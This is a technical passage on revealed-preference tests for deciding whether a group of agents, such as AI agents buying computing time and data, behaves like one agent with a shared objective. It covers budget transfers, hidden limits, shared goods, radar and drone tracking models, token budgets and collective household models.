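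Suppose two programs send $q_1$ and $q_2$ thousand queries an hour to the same server, and each thousand is worth 12 minus the total sent, because the server slows down under load. Program $i$ gets $q_i(12-q_1-q_2)$, and the potential is

$$V=12(q_1+q_2)-q_1^2-q_2^2-q_1q_2.$$

The potential is highest when each program sends 4 thousand queries, which is also the Nash equilibrium. Each program then gets 16, but would get 18 if both sent 3 thousand. So the pair's behaviour maximises a single function that neither program has as its goal, and both do worse than they could have by agreeing to send fewer queries.

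Deb (2009), in *A testable model of consumption with externalities*, shows that data can refute the hypothesis that players are in equilibrium in a game with a concave potential. In Krishnamurthy's statement of the test, each player has its own budget, and a record passes if there are numbers $\phi_t$ and multipliers $\lambda^i_t>0$ such that

$$\phi_s\ \le\ \phi_t+\sum_i\lambda^i_t\,p_t\cdot(x^i_s-x^i_t)\qquad\text{for all } s,t.$$

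The group has one utility number per day, the value of the potential, and each member has its own multiplier. The derivation is the same as for a single agent, because in equilibrium the slope of the potential with respect to player $i$'s bundle is $\lambda^i_t p_t$. For $M$ players and $N$ days, the condition is a linear program with $N^2$ constraints and $(M+1)N$ unknowns.

Agents that each maximise their own utility independently also pass this test. Each agent's choices satisfy $u^i_s\le u^i_t+\lambda^i_t\,p_t\cdot(x^i_s-x^i_t)$. Adding these inequalities over all agents and setting $\phi_t=\sum_i u^i_t$ gives Deb's condition.

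A fully cooperative team also passes if its members pursue one concave objective but can't share money, since that objective serves as the potential. The test therefore can't distinguish between strangers, rivals and teammates. Krishnamurthy suggests using it to identify malicious cooperation among agents moving around a field of sensors, where harmless agents position themselves at random. But agents that each avoid the sensors for their own reasons would also pass.

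The test also becomes weaker as the group grows. With two days of data, a record fails only if on both days every member could have afforded its own bundle from the other day, and at least one of them would have had money left over. The whole group therefore passes if even one member could not have afforded its other bundle on one of the days. The random agent from the earlier power calculation contradicts itself one time in nine. Ten such agents fail the changing-weights test about 69 per cent of the time, since a single contradiction is enough. They fail Deb's test only if all ten contradict themselves at once, which happens about once in 3.5 billion tries.

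### The four sets of inequalities

There are now four tests, which differ only in whether the members share utility numbers and whether they share multipliers.

| Utility numbers | Multipliers | Inequality, for all $s,t$ (and all $i$ where utility numbers are separate) | Behaviour it describes | Which other tests a passing record must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Shared | $v^i_s\le v^i_t+\Lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x^i_s-x^i_t)$ | A group with one budget, fixed weights and concave utilities; independent agents whose values of money move in proportion | All three |
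| Separate | Separate | $u^i_s\le u^i_t+\lambda^i_t\,p_t\cdot(x^i_s-x^i_t)$ | A group with one budget and changing weights; any independent agents with budgets of their own | Deb's test |
| Shared | Shared | $\phi_s\le\phi_t+\Lambda_t\,p_t\cdot\sum_i(x^i_s-x^i_t)$ | A group with one budget and any fixed objective that rises with quantity (GARP on the totals) | Deb's test |
| Shared | Separate | $\phi_s\le\phi_t+\sum_i\lambda^i_t\,p_t\cdot(x^i_s-x^i_t)$ | Players in equilibrium in a concave potential game; a team with one concave objective and separate budgets | None |

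All the implications hold because shared multipliers are a special case of separate ones, and because adding the inequalities over members turns separate utility numbers into shared ones.

The implications don't hold in reverse. The pair with the budget of 8 passes the changing-weights test but fails GARP on its totals. The pair that bought (3, 3) between them on both days passes GARP on its totals but fails the changing-weights test, because one of its members fails GARP. This second pair passes Deb's test, which could be because each agent has its own budget and wants the two of them to hold equal amounts of computing time and data. Each agent's purchase would then be the best it can make given what its partner buys. Passing both the changing-weights test and GARP on the totals doesn't guarantee fixed weights either, as the record with B's purchases tripled shows.

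None of the four tests requires contact between the agents, so a pass leaves several kinds of group in play.

### Moving money between members

An observer who can change who holds the money may be able to tell some of these groups apart. In the earlier example, one agent wants only computing time and the other wants only data. Their allowances are 4 and 2, an hour costs 1 and a batch costs 2, so they buy 4 hours and 1 batch. If the observer moves 1 from the first agent's allowance to the second's and prices stay the same, separate agents will buy 3 hours and 1.5 batches. A group with one shared budget and a fixed objective will still buy 4 hours and 1 batch if that was its single best choice, because it can afford exactly the same joint choices as before. This holds whether or not the objective is a weighted sum. Economists call this prediction income pooling and have tested it on households.

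If purchases change, the agents may still be coordinating. Krishnamurthy describes member weights as bargaining power, and a member that could leave and take its money would plausibly have more of it. Suppose the group sets each member's weight equal to the share of the money it brings in. The transfer then changes the weights from 2/3 and 1/3 to 1/2 each, and the group buys 3 hours and 1.5 batches, just as the strangers would. No series of prices and transfers can distinguish this group from strangers, because both would always make the same purchases.

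Agents may have separate objectives even if their purchases don't change. Profit-seeking agents with money to spare stop buying when another unit would cost more than it earns, so a small cut in their allowances makes no difference. The observer can detect this by also raising the total allowance.

| | Move money from A to B, same total | Raise every allowance |
|---|---|---|
| One shared budget, fixed weights | No change | Purchases change |
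| One shared budget, weights follow the money | Purchases change | Purchases change |
| Separate agents that spend their whole allowance | Purchases change | Purchases change |
| Separate profit-seekers with money to spare | No change | No change |

Agents that don't pool their money can also pass a test based on totals if they buy something they all use. Suppose two agents have budgets of 6 each, hours and batches both cost 1, and every batch goes into a store that both agents can read. Each agent's utility is the logarithm of its own hours plus the logarithm of the number of batches in the store. In equilibrium, each buys 4 hours and 2 batches. After a transfer of 1, the poorer agent buys 4 hours and 1 batch, and the richer one buys 4 hours and 3 batches. The totals stay at 8 hours and 4 batches, as they would if the agents pooled their money. But the agents act alone, and both would be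 better off if each bought 3 hours and 3 batches. An observer who sees only the totals would wrongly conclude that they pool their money, although one who sees who paid for each batch would notice the shift.

The observer should choose the transfers at random. If an operator moves money to A because A has more work to do, a pooled group may also spend more on A that day, and the transfer will look like the cause. If the agents can pay each other, they could also undo the transfer without the purchase log showing it.

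Another test is to stop the agents from communicating. If they reach their joint choices by exchanging messages, those choices should get worse by the group's own standard when the messages stop. But agents with a common plan may not need messages. The group with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 can carry out its plan if each agent spends its agreed fraction of the budget, so stopping the messages would change nothing. Independent agents, meanwhile, may use messages to warn each other that a supplier is down, and losing those warnings would change what they buy. A change in behaviour therefore shows that the messages affected the agents' choices, but does not by itself show that the agents share an objective.

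The observer could also regroup the agents, as researchers in multi-agent IRL also do. Suppose the agents share a budget of 6, and the observer replaces the data agent with one that the group weights the same as the computing agent. The computing agent's spending then falls from 4 to 3, though its own goal, the prices and the total are unchanged. If it had a separate allowance of 4, it would keep spending 4 whoever its partner was. Regrouping is especially useful when there are no individual allowances to move.

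### When a group counts as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) are concerned that simple AI systems could inadvertently form a larger agent with goals that none of those systems has. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, they define a group as one agent if a model that treats it as a single rational agent correctly predicts what the group does, including when someone intervenes to change its circumstances.

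The lower layer of their models contains events, such as decisions, states of the world and rewards. The upper layer contains the rules that generate those events, such as an agent's policy or the way a reward depends on an action. A policy belongs to an agent if some fixed utility makes it a best response to the other rules, however they are set. A constant utility would make every policy a best response, so a *non-trivial* agent's policy must also differ between at least two settings of the other rules. This requirement serves much the same purpose as local non-satiation in revealed preference theory.

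To treat a group as one agent, the analyst builds a simpler model that merges the members' decisions into one. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if changing a rule in the detailed model and then simplifying gives the same distribution of outcomes as simplifying first and then making the corresponding change. This must also hold when no rule changes, so the simpler model must fit ordinary behaviour. A revealed-preference test checks something like this fit, plus the response to prices.

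According to one proposition in the paper, a group is at most a trivial agent if its members' policies never respond to changes in the other rules. (The proposition assumes that every change in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one, and that simplifying loses none of the information behind the group's decision.) The program that mechanically spends half its budget on each good satisfies GARP at any prices, but it would still spend half its money on data if its task changed so that data became worthless. Combining many such programs doesn't produce an agent either.

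The paper's main example is actor-critic learning, a common design in reinforcement learning. One component, the critic, aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The other, the actor, chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither component maximises the actual reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version, a single agent maximising the actual reward is a valid abstraction of the pair. This objective is not a weighted sum of the components' utilities. The actor's utility is the predicted reward, so a pair maximising such a sum would have the critic overstate the rewards.

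Two agents can share a goal without counting as one agent. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, both receive 1 if they both choose 0, and otherwise they get nothing. A single agent would always choose 1 for both. But two agents that each respond to the other can also keep choosing 0, since neither gains by switching alone, so the one-agent model gives the wrong predictions. If each agent instead chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt, both choose 1, and the pair counts as one agent.

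Sharing a goal isn't necessary either. If two agents never interact and each maximises its own utility on its own budget, their joint decision always maximises the sum of their utilities within the two budgets. This remains true if someone changes what either agent wants, so a model with one agent, two budgets and the summed utility is a valid abstraction. This result is derived here from the paper's definitions. It means that the definitions, like the changing-weights test, don't distinguish strangers from collaborators. That seems acceptable for a theory of when a one-agent description predicts well, and the paper mentions a market of buyers and sellers as something we might intuitively consider a collective agent. The definitions do exclude a model with a single pooled budget, because a transfer between the two agents would change their purchases, but the model would predict no change.

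The paper also measures how closely a group resembles one agent. It simulates five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each vote on how much to pollute. It then changes the citizens' preferences in many ways, and a model that treats each country as a single agent predicts pollution after changes it has not seen. The baseline always predicts the outcome with unchanged preferences.

| How the country decides | Reduction in prediction error against the baseline |
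|---|---|
| Maximises the sum of citizens' utilities, with payments that make honest reporting worthwhile | 95.0% |
| Takes the median vote | 88.6% |
| Lets a randomly chosen citizen decide | −9.3% |

The one-agent model is exactly right for countries that maximise the sum, so the remaining 5 per cent of error must come from fitting the model. Median voting scores almost as well, even though it doesn't maximise a sum of utilities. The result for the random citizen is harder to interpret because part of the error comes from not knowing who will be chosen, which no model could remove. The score therefore mixes unpredictability with a lack of agency.

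## Where the shared-resource assumption fails

Every test so far requires the observer to know what else the group could have chosen. The tests assume that there is one limit on total cost each day, that the group spends right up to it, and that the group's own purchases don't move prices. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the observer may count alternatives the group never had, which tends to make the tests reject groups that do have a common objective. The observer may also miss alternatives that were available, which tends to make the tests pass groups without one.

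### A hidden second limit

The two agents with the budget of 8 bought totals of (3, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 3) at prices (1, 2), which fail GARP. Suppose the supplier never sells more than 2 units of whichever good is cheaper that day, and the observer doesn't know this. A group that wants as many units as possible will buy 2 batches on day 1 and spend the other 6 on 3 hours. On day 2 it will buy 2 hours and 3 batches. These are the totals that failed, so the test rejects a group with a fixed objective. The observer wrongly assumes the group could have bought (2, 3) for 7 on day 1, when the supplier would have refused to sell the third batch.

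Forges and Minelli (2009), in *Afriat's theorem for general budget sets*, extend Afriat's theorem to limits that aren't linear. The observer writes the limit on day $t$ as $g_t(x)\le 0$, where $g_t$ is a known continuous function that rises with the quantities, and the observed choice must lie exactly on the limit, so that $g_t(x_t)=0$. In Krishnamurthy's statement of the theorem, some increasing utility explains the record exactly when there are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t>0$ with

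$$u_s\ \le\ u_t+\lambda_t\,g_t(x_s)\qquad\text{for all } s,t.$$

With a linear budget, $g_t(x)$ is $p_t\cdot(x-x_t)$ and these are the Afriat inequalities. Krishnamurthy notes that the theorem also handles several limits at once, because a choice meets them all when the largest of their functions is at most zero. In the example, the day 1 limit is

$$g_1(h,b)=\max(2h+b-8,\ b-2).$$

This is 0 at (3, 2) and 1 at (2, 3), so the second bundle was unavailable. The same happens on day 2, and the record passes.

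A cap on batches doesn't rise with the number of hours, so it doesn't quite meet Krishnamurthy's condition. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) states the theorem with a weaker condition that covers caps, under which $g_t$ must never fall as quantities rise and must have no flat peaks. This makes the test slightly weaker. On day 1 the bundle (2, 2) would have left 2 unspent, but it can still tie with (3, 2) under the test because it is at the cap.

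The larger problem is that the observer has to know the limits. If the observer can invent them after seeing the choices, every record passes, because a cap on each good equal to what the group bought that day would explain any purchases. Evidence for a limit therefore has to come from a source other than the choices, such as the supplier's contract or a log of refused orders.

The repair also means giving up concave utilities, which the theory of member weights relies on. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2012) note that with linear budgets, assuming convex preferences adds no condition beyond GARP for a single buyer. Preferences are convex if a mixture of two bundles is never worse than both of them. In *Revealed Convex Preference*, Quah and Tang (2026) explain that with nonlinear budgets a convex preference has to meet strictly stronger conditions than GARP, and they give a practical algorithm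 for checking them. GARP is still enough if the unaffordable bundles form a convex set, as they do under many volume discounts. They don't form a convex set when a spending limit is combined with a cap. On day 1, for example, (5, 0) and (0, 3) were unavailable, but their midpoint, (2.5, 1.5), was available.

When all the limits are linear, the tangent argument behind Afriat's inequalities gives a simpler test for concave utilities. Each limit $k$ gets its own multiplier $\Lambda_{k,t}\ge0$ on each day, which is zero if the group didn't reach that limit. If $a_{k,t}$ lists how much of limit $k$ one unit of each good uses up, fixed weights require

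$$v^i_s\ \le\ v^i_t+\sum_k\Lambda_{k,t}\,a_{k,t}\cdot(x^i_s-x^i_t)\qquad\text{for all } i,s,t,$$

and the multipliers must together put a positive price on every good. In the example, another unit of money buys half an hour, so its multiplier is ½. Raising the cap by 1 lets the group swap half an hour for a batch, a gain of ½ again. With these values the inequalities for the group's totals require only that both days have the same utility, which they do, at 5 units each. But every extra limit adds a free number for each day, which makes the test easier to pass.

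A hidden limit is much less of a problem if it is the same every day. Every recorded bundle then satisfied the limit, so the group could have chosen any of them that it could afford on a given day. If each day's choice was the group's single best option, the group strictly preferred it to the other recorded bundles it could afford that day, and no contradictory cycle can form. A constant limit can therefore cause a false rejection only when the group is indifferent between some of its options. An observer who finds a contradiction should check whether some limit changed with the prices, as the supplier's cap did.

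### Budgets that members can't pool

A team with fixed, equal weights would also have made these purchases if its members had the separate allowances from the previous section and couldn't pass money to each other. This team maximises $U^A+U^B$, the sum of the utilities constructed earlier, on both days, but the fixed-weights test and GARP on the totals both reject it.

To fix this, the observer can apply the general theorem to the joint choice, with a separate budget limit for each member. The record then passes, because on each day one member couldn't have afforded its bundle from the other day. But, as with Deb's test, very few comparisons remain when the group is large. If the observer doesn't know whether the members can pool their money, the budget-transfer test from the previous section may show whether they can.

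### Goods that all members use at once

So far each unit has gone to one agent. A common data set or a shared memory works differently, because the group pays for it once and every member uses all of it. Suppose member $i$ gets private goods $q^i$ and everyone uses the shared goods $z$, which have market prices $P_t$. At the group's best choice, what the members would together pay for one more unit of a shared good equals its market price. Economists who study households therefore give each member a *personalised price* $\pi^i_t\ge0$ for the shared goods, also called a Lindahl price, with

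$$\sum_i\pi^i_t=P_t.$$

The group then passes the changing-weights test if some split of the prices makes every member satisfy GARP, where member $i$ faces prices $(p_t,\pi^i_t)$ and gets $(q^i_t,z_t)$. The adding-up argument from the private-goods proof still works because the members' payments for the shared goods sum to what the group paid.

Suppose A uses computing time and data, B uses only data, and the data go into a common store.

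| | Market prices (hour, batch) | A's hours | Batches in the store | Personalised prices of a batch (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 3 | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Day 2 | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

An observer who charges A the full price of the data will reject this group, because on each day A's bundle would cost 7 and its bundle from the other day would cost only 5. At the personalised prices, A's day 1 bundle costs 2.5 and its day 2 bundle would have cost 3.5, so A reveals no preference between them on day 1. B is consistent too, since on day 2 it couldn't have afforded 3 batches at its own price. The group may have given B priority on day 1, leaving A with more data than it would have bought for itself.

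The observer doesn't see how the prices split and has to search for a split that works. With fixed weights, the search is still a linear program, because the observer can solve for each personalised price multiplied by the shared multiplier. With changing weights, that substitution doesn't work, and the observer needs a mixed-integer program, where some unknowns must be 0 or 1. Such a program can take far longer to solve. Krishnamurthy uses one for a related problem, where the observer can't see exactly what each agent got.

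The freedom to split prices also makes the test much weaker. If two members share every good, no two-day record can fail it. Whenever the group's purchases look contradictory, it bought more of some goods on day 1 and more of others on day 2. The observer can assume A paid on day 2 only for the goods the group had more of on day 1, so A couldn't have afforded the day 1 bundle that day. The observer can likewise assume B paid on day 1 only for the other goods, so B couldn't have afforded the day 2 bundle that day. Each member then reveals a preference on at most one day, so neither member's choices can conflict.

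### Congestion and prices the group moves

In the earlier server example, each thousand queries an hour is worth 12 minus the total sent by both programs. Suppose the server's owner charges $p$ per thousand. If each program maximises its own profit and ignores the delay it causes the other, it sends $(12-p)/3$ thousand queries. At a price of 3, each sends 3 thousand and earns 9, but each would earn just over 10 if both sent 2.25 thousand.

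These programs still pass the fixed-weights test at every set of prices. They send exactly as many queries as a group would if $q$ thousand queries were worth $12q-1.5q^2$ to the program that sent them and had no effect on the other program. The test accepts this inefficient pair because it assumes that each member's utility depends only on its own bundle.

One repair is to treat each program's queries as a shared good that the other program dislikes, so the other program's personalised price for them is negative. For an efficient pair at a market price of 3, A's price for its own queries is 5.25 and B's price for them is −2.25, which add up to 3. For the inefficient pair, the true values are 3 and −3, which add up to 0. The observer can't get these values from the choices alone, and the test rules out very little if it allows any negative prices. The observer therefore needs a separate measurement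 of how much one program slows the other. Krishnamurthy mentions congestion games as a type of potential game, so Deb's test may suit them, but passing it shows only that the behaviour is consistent with equilibrium.

A group that buys enough can also change the prices. Suppose each good costs 1 per unit if the group buys up to 2 units, 2 per unit if it buys 3, and 3 per unit if it buys 4. A group that has 8 to spend and wants as many whole units as possible can get 5, as either (3, 2) or (2, 3), and each bundle costs 8. If it picks one on day 1 and the other on day 2, the purchase log is the same as the one that failed GARP. The observer, using each day's final prices, wrongly calculates that the other bundle would have cost 7.

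Volume discounts cause the opposite error. Suppose hours and batches each cost 2 a unit, or 1 a unit for anyone who buys at least 6 of that good. A group with a budget of 6 that chooses by coin toss each morning might buy (6, 0) one day and (0, 6) the next. It has the same options on both days, but the recorded prices are (1, 2) and then (2, 1), so it seems to respond sensibly to prices and passes GARP. With these options the record couldn't have failed, so passing isn't evidence of a shared objective.

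The general theorem covers both cases if the observer replaces the final prices with the supplier's whole price schedule. Forges and Minelli (2006), in *Afriat's Theorem for General Budgets*, apply their result to market games, where the traders' own orders determine prices, and find observable restrictions that characterise the equilibrium outcomes. However, the observer needs to know what the group would have paid for quantities it never bought, which a purchase log doesn't record.

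### Money left over and choices from a menu

GARP relies on local non-satiation, as *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) notes, and a group that always wants more never leaves money unspent.

In practice, an observer may take the budget to be whatever the group spent, which hides any underspending. A group with an allowance of 12 that spends 8 can then appear efficient, even though the other 4 would have helped its members. The same assumption can also make the test reject an agent that met its goal. An agent with 10 to spend, whose task needs any 5 units, might buy (3, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 3) at prices (1, 2). Both times it completes its task without spending the full 10 and has no reason to look for a cheaper combination, but the test rejects its choices.

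If leftover money is useful, the observer can treat it as another good with a price of 1, so that the group counts as spending its whole allowance. Suppose the group that bought these totals had 8 on day 1 and 10 on day 2, and kept 2 in reserve on day 2. The day 2 purchases and reserve together would have cost 9 on day 1, which was more than the group had. The contradiction disappears, and a preference for holding a reserve along with more goods can explain the record. For this approach, the observer needs a record of allowances as well as purchases. It doesn't help when unspent allowance expires, because the group gains nothing by saving.

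Agents often have to choose from a short menu, such as three sizes of server. If the menu of bundles stays fixed and only prices change, the menu is one of the constant limits discussed earlier, so false rejections come only from ties. If the menu changes, the observer can ignore prices and work with the options directly. Quah and Tang describe a theorem by Marcel Richter for this case. It requires a list of everything the agent ever picks from each menu. Some preference has exactly those picks as its best options if and only if the list satisfies a condition that rules out cycles. To get the full list, the observer has to offer each menu many times, and a single careless pick then counts as a best option.

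When agents choose from menus, an efficient choice also may not maximize any weighted sum of their utilities, because that result depends on concave utilities and a convex set of options. Suppose two agents can earn 3 and 0 dollars, 1 and 1, or 0 and 3. The middle option is efficient, but one of the extremes has a higher weighted sum whatever the weights. An observer who doesn't know the utilities can still explain the middle choice by rescaling the rewards, for instance by counting 3 dollars as 1.5 and 1 dollar as 1. An observer who treats dollars as utilities would wrongly conclude that the choice was inefficient.

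### The budget in the radar and drone papers

The agents in the engineering papers don't buy anything, so their budget has to come from something other than spending. Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, derive a budget from how a radar tracks a target. The radar uses a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction of the target's motion with noisy measurements. The price vector $\alpha$ describes how erratically the target moves in each direction, the response $\beta$ describes how precisely the radar measures it, and the budget is $\alpha\cdot\beta\le1$. They interpret $\alpha\cdot\beta$ as a signal-to-noise ratio, which the radar's resources limit.

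According to their 2019 lemma, this budget implies an upper bound on the precision of the tracker's estimate. Krishnamurthy's later monograph changes "implies" to "is equivalent to". Snow and Krishnamurthy's 2025 paper on drones also states an equivalence and cites the 2019 lemma for it. All three argue that precision rises monotonically with the relevant variables, but this isn't enough to make a limit linear.

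A one-dimensional case shows how far apart the two limits are. Suppose the target takes random steps with variance $q$, and the radar measures its position with error variance $r$. In the long run, the variance $P$ of the tracker's predictions satisfies

$$P^2=q\,(P+r).$$

If the precision $1/P$ may not exceed ¼, then $P$ must be at least 4. When $q=1$, this requires $r\ge12$, so the radar's measurement precision $1/r$ can be at most 1/12. When $q=2$, it requires $r\ge4$, so $1/r$ can be at most 1/4. Doubling the target's movement from $q=1$ to $q=2$ therefore triples the maximum measurement precision. Under a linear budget, which limits $q\times(1/r)$, the same change would halve that maximum, so the two limits can't be equivalent.

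The drone paper swaps the roles. The radar's measurement precision is now the price and the drones' manoeuvring is the purchase. The drones want to stay hidden, so they keep the radar's average precision below a bound, and the paper claims that this precision increases with manoeuvring. But in its own model manoeuvres make the motion noisier, and by the equation above a larger $q$ gives a larger $P$, which means lower precision. To keep precision at or below ¼, a drone needs $q\ge1$ when $r=12$ and $q\ge2$ when $r=4$. Staying hidden sets a minimum on manoeuvring, whereas the linear budget sets a maximum. An appendix extends the claim to a more elaborate tracker, but there it reasons as if manoeuvres changed the measurement noise rather than the motion noise. (Both one-dimensional calculations are derived here from the papers' models, not taken from a published correction.)

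The theorems about groups with linear budgets don't depend on any of this, but their application to drones does. If the drones like to manoeuvre and face only a minimum, they don't have to trade one drone's manoeuvres against another's. A shared fuel supply might give them a linear limit, but then the radar's signal wouldn't set the prices. The papers state that the bound of 1 is without loss of generality. This is true of the budget's size, because the observer can rescale the prices, but it doesn't justify the linear form. The simulations can't test the linear form either, because they generate the drones' behaviour from the same linear budget.

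Krishnamurthy's radar-network example has a similar difficulty. It justifies the shared budget by a limit on the radars' total power, but takes the prices from the target's manoeuvres. If power were the only limit, a watt would use up the same amount of the budget however the target moved. Prices would then never change, and every record would pass the test. In another example from the 2019 paper, a radar divides its time between targets under a linear limit on average precision. The fractions of time must also add up to no more than 1, but the model omits this limit. Since the limit is constant, omitting it should do little harm.

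The 2019 paper also contains a better approach, which takes a nonlinear constraint directly from the tracker's equation and applies the theorem of Forges and Minelli. In this version, the radar minimises its effort while keeping the uncertainty of its estimate from exceeding a ceiling. The observer must know the radar's tracking model and assume that the radar operates exactly at the ceiling. If the ceiling is constant, that assumption is easy to check, because the uncertainty calculated from each observation should be the same.

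### Tokens, tool calls and deadlines

Language-model agents fit the assumption less well than they first seem to. Their operators usually pay a listed price per token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes, and several agents may draw on one account, but each agent's token use depends on the steps it chooses. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that input tokens account for most of the cost of coding tasks, even when the provider stores text it has already processed so that it doesn't have to process it again. An agent typically calls the model many times, and each call may resend the accumulated record of the task.

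When each call resends an agent's whole record, the number of tokens a call uses depends on which agent makes it. Suppose each call adds 1,000 tokens to the record. One agent that makes 20 calls sends 210,000 tokens, while two agents with separate records that make 10 calls each send 110,000 in total. An observer who treats calls as the goods can't apply GARP to the group's totals, because the same number of calls uses different numbers of tokens depending on how the agents divide them. The observer needs to use a nonlinear limit on the joint choice instead, which requires knowing how each agent's record grows.

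Agents also don't control their token use very precisely. *TokenCast* (2026), which forecasts token use while an agent works, cites earlier findings that runs of the same task can differ in token use by a factor of up to 30. An observer who treats each run's token use as a deliberate choice will find contradictions that come from chance. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* reports that agents' forecasts of their own token use give a useful but coarse signal, which might support early budget alerts. So neither the operator nor the agent can set a limit that closely matches what a task will need. A generous limit leaves tokens unused, while a tight one may cut off the work partway, and in neither case has the agent chosen how many tokens to use.

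Some of the tokens agents use also contribute very little to the result. *TokenCast* replayed recorded runs with a budget control and saved 21.3 per cent of the tokens at a matched level of completion. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that a more careful specification can substantially reduce token use for some coding tasks. If the instructions change between observations, the agents' choices may therefore change even when prices and goals do not. The observer should keep the task and its wording fixed, and average over repeated runs.

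Other resources depart from the assumption in their own ways.

| Resource | When one linear budget fits | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | The agents divide a fixed number of machine-hours | They run on the same machine at once and slow each other down |
| Tool calls | One allowance covers the whole group | Each agent has its own cap, or a provider limits calls per minute |
| Deadlines | The agents take turns, so one agent's minute is lost to the others | They work in parallel, and the same hour is available to each of them |
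| Stored data | Each agent buys its own copy | All the agents read the same copy |

Parallel work is probably the easiest of these cases to misread. The operator sets one deadline for the group, but it limits each agent separately. Four agents with a one-hour deadline have four agent-hours between them, yet an agent that finishes early can't give its remaining minutes to another.

An observer who runs the experiment can avoid most of these problems by designing the budget. The agents would draw on one account, see fixed prices before each round, buy in small units and be able to spend leftover money on something they value. The log should include completed purchases and also refused and delayed requests, which are often the only sign of a limit the observer didn't know about.

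## Household spending: testing groups whose choices are partly hidden

An agent's log usually shows who bought what, but a household survey records what the family bought and only occasionally who consumed it. Economists developed group tests for this kind of record. They had traditionally used the *unitary model*, which treats a household as a single buyer and requires its total purchases to satisfy GARP. In 1988 and 1992 Pierre-André Chiappori proposed the *collective model*, in which each member has their own preferences and the household's joint choice is Pareto-efficient. This is the changing-weights hypothesis, because the weight on each member's preferences can shift, for instance when one partner gets a pay rise.

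Martin Browning and Chiappori extended the model in 1998 to goods that members share and to members who care about each other's consumption. Using Canadian budget surveys, they rejected the single-buyer model for couples but not for people living alone, and they couldn't reject the collective model for couples. But their test assumed a particular formula for demand, so a wrong formula could have caused the rejection. In 2007, Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen derived revealed-preference conditions that need no such formula. They first applied these conditions to real data in *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (2009).

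### What totals alone can reject

If the observer knows only the totals, the collective model is very hard to reject. When there are no more goods than members, every record fits the model, because each good could have gone to a different member, and someone who consumes only one good can't make contradictory choices. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2008), in *The Revealed Preference Approach to Collective Consumption Behavior*, note that rejecting the general model for $M$ members requires at least $M+1$ goods and $M+1$ observations.

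A couple can fail the test on three days of purchases. There are three goods, and each day a different one costs 3 while the other two cost 1 each. The couple always buys one unit of the expensive good. Suppose each partner liked some other day's purchase at least as much as day 1's. Then the couple could have bought both of the other days' purchases on day 1 for a total of 2, satisfied both partners and had money left over. So at least one partner must like day 1's purchase best, and the same reasoning applies to days 2 and 3. Two people can't have three favourites between them, so the couple fails. A household of three with the same purchases would pass.

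When the split is hidden, the observer also can't distinguish a group with fixed weights from a single buyer. If the totals satisfy GARP, the observer can suppose that every member always got an equal share of everything. Dividing the group's utility numbers by the number of members then solves the fixed-weights inequalities. The tripled record from earlier passed GARP on its totals but failed the fixed-weights test, which an observer would have missed without the individual bundles.

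### The test when some of the split is known

Surveys sometimes record part of how spending is split between household members. Economists call an amount *assignable* if they can attribute it to one member and it doesn't affect the others. For example, driving to work may be assignable, but a family trip isn't. Some data sets record much more of the split, such as the data on Dutch couples' individual spending that *Married with children* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2012) uses.

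Suppose all goods are private. On day $t$ the observer knows the totals $X_t$ and a minimum $a^i_t$ for each member, which may be zero. The observer wants to know whether some division of the rest lets every member satisfy GARP. The Afriat inequalities are no longer linear here, because they multiply an unknown multiplier by an unknown bundle. GARP involves only cost comparisons, and a bundle's cost is linear in its quantities, but which comparisons matter depends on how the observer divides the goods.

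Cherchye and colleagues solve this with a mixed-integer linear program that tracks the comparisons with binary unknowns. For each member $i$ and each pair of days $s$ and $t$, $r^i_{st}$ is 1 if the member's day $s$ bundle counts as revealed preferred to the day $t$ bundle, directly or through a chain, and 0 otherwise. In the table, $b^i_t$ is what the group spends on member $i$ on day $t$, and $K$ is any number larger than every day's budget.

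| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| $\sum_i x^i_t=X_t$ | The members' bundles add up to the recorded totals |
| $x^i_t\ge a^i_t$ | Each member gets at least the amount known to be theirs |
| $b^i_t=p_t\cdot x^i_t$ | A member's share of spending is the cost of their bundle |
| $b^i_s-p_s\cdot x^i_t<K\,r^i_{st}$ | If the day $t$ bundle would have cost no more on day $s$, then $r^i_{st}=1$ |
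| $r^i_{su}+r^i_{ut}\le1+r^i_{st}$ | If $s$ is preferred to $u$ and $u$ to $t$, then $s$ is preferred to $t$ |
| $b^i_t-p_t\cdot x^i_s\le K(1-r^i_{st})$ | If $r^i_{st}=1$, the day $t$ bundle cost no more on day $t$ than the day $s$ bundle would have |

The last constraint rules out contradictions in which a member bought the day $t$ bundle even though they preferred the day $s$ bundle and it was cheaper at the time. Solvers can't handle the strict inequality in the fourth constraint, so the analyst adds a tiny margin to its left side. If the program has a solution, the record passes.

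When members share every good, the bundles are known and the program searches over personalised prices instead. It can also handle a mixture, as long as each good is either entirely private or entirely shared. If a good may be partly both, the program has to multiply unknown prices by unknown quantities, so it is no longer linear. For that general case, Cherchye and colleagues give a condition that every collective household must meet, but a couple with five or more observations and no assignable amounts can meet this condition even when the model doesn't fit.

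### How hidden splits help a group pass

The pair of agents that bought (3, 3) between them on both days faced prices of (1, 2) on day 1 and (2, 1) on day 2. A got (0, 3) and then (3, 0), which violates GARP, and B got the rest. An observer with only part of this information may miss the violation, because the program looks for a more favourable split.

| What the observer knows | A's bundles in a split that passes | B's bundles in that split |
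|---|---|---|
| Totals only | (1.5, 1.5), (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5), (1.5, 1.5) |
| Also that A got 3 batches on day 1 and 3 hours on day 2 | (2, 3), (3, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 3) |
| Also that B got 3 hours on day 1 | (0, 3), (3, 2) | (3, 0), (0, 1) |
| Also that B got at least 1.5 batches on day 2 | None | None |

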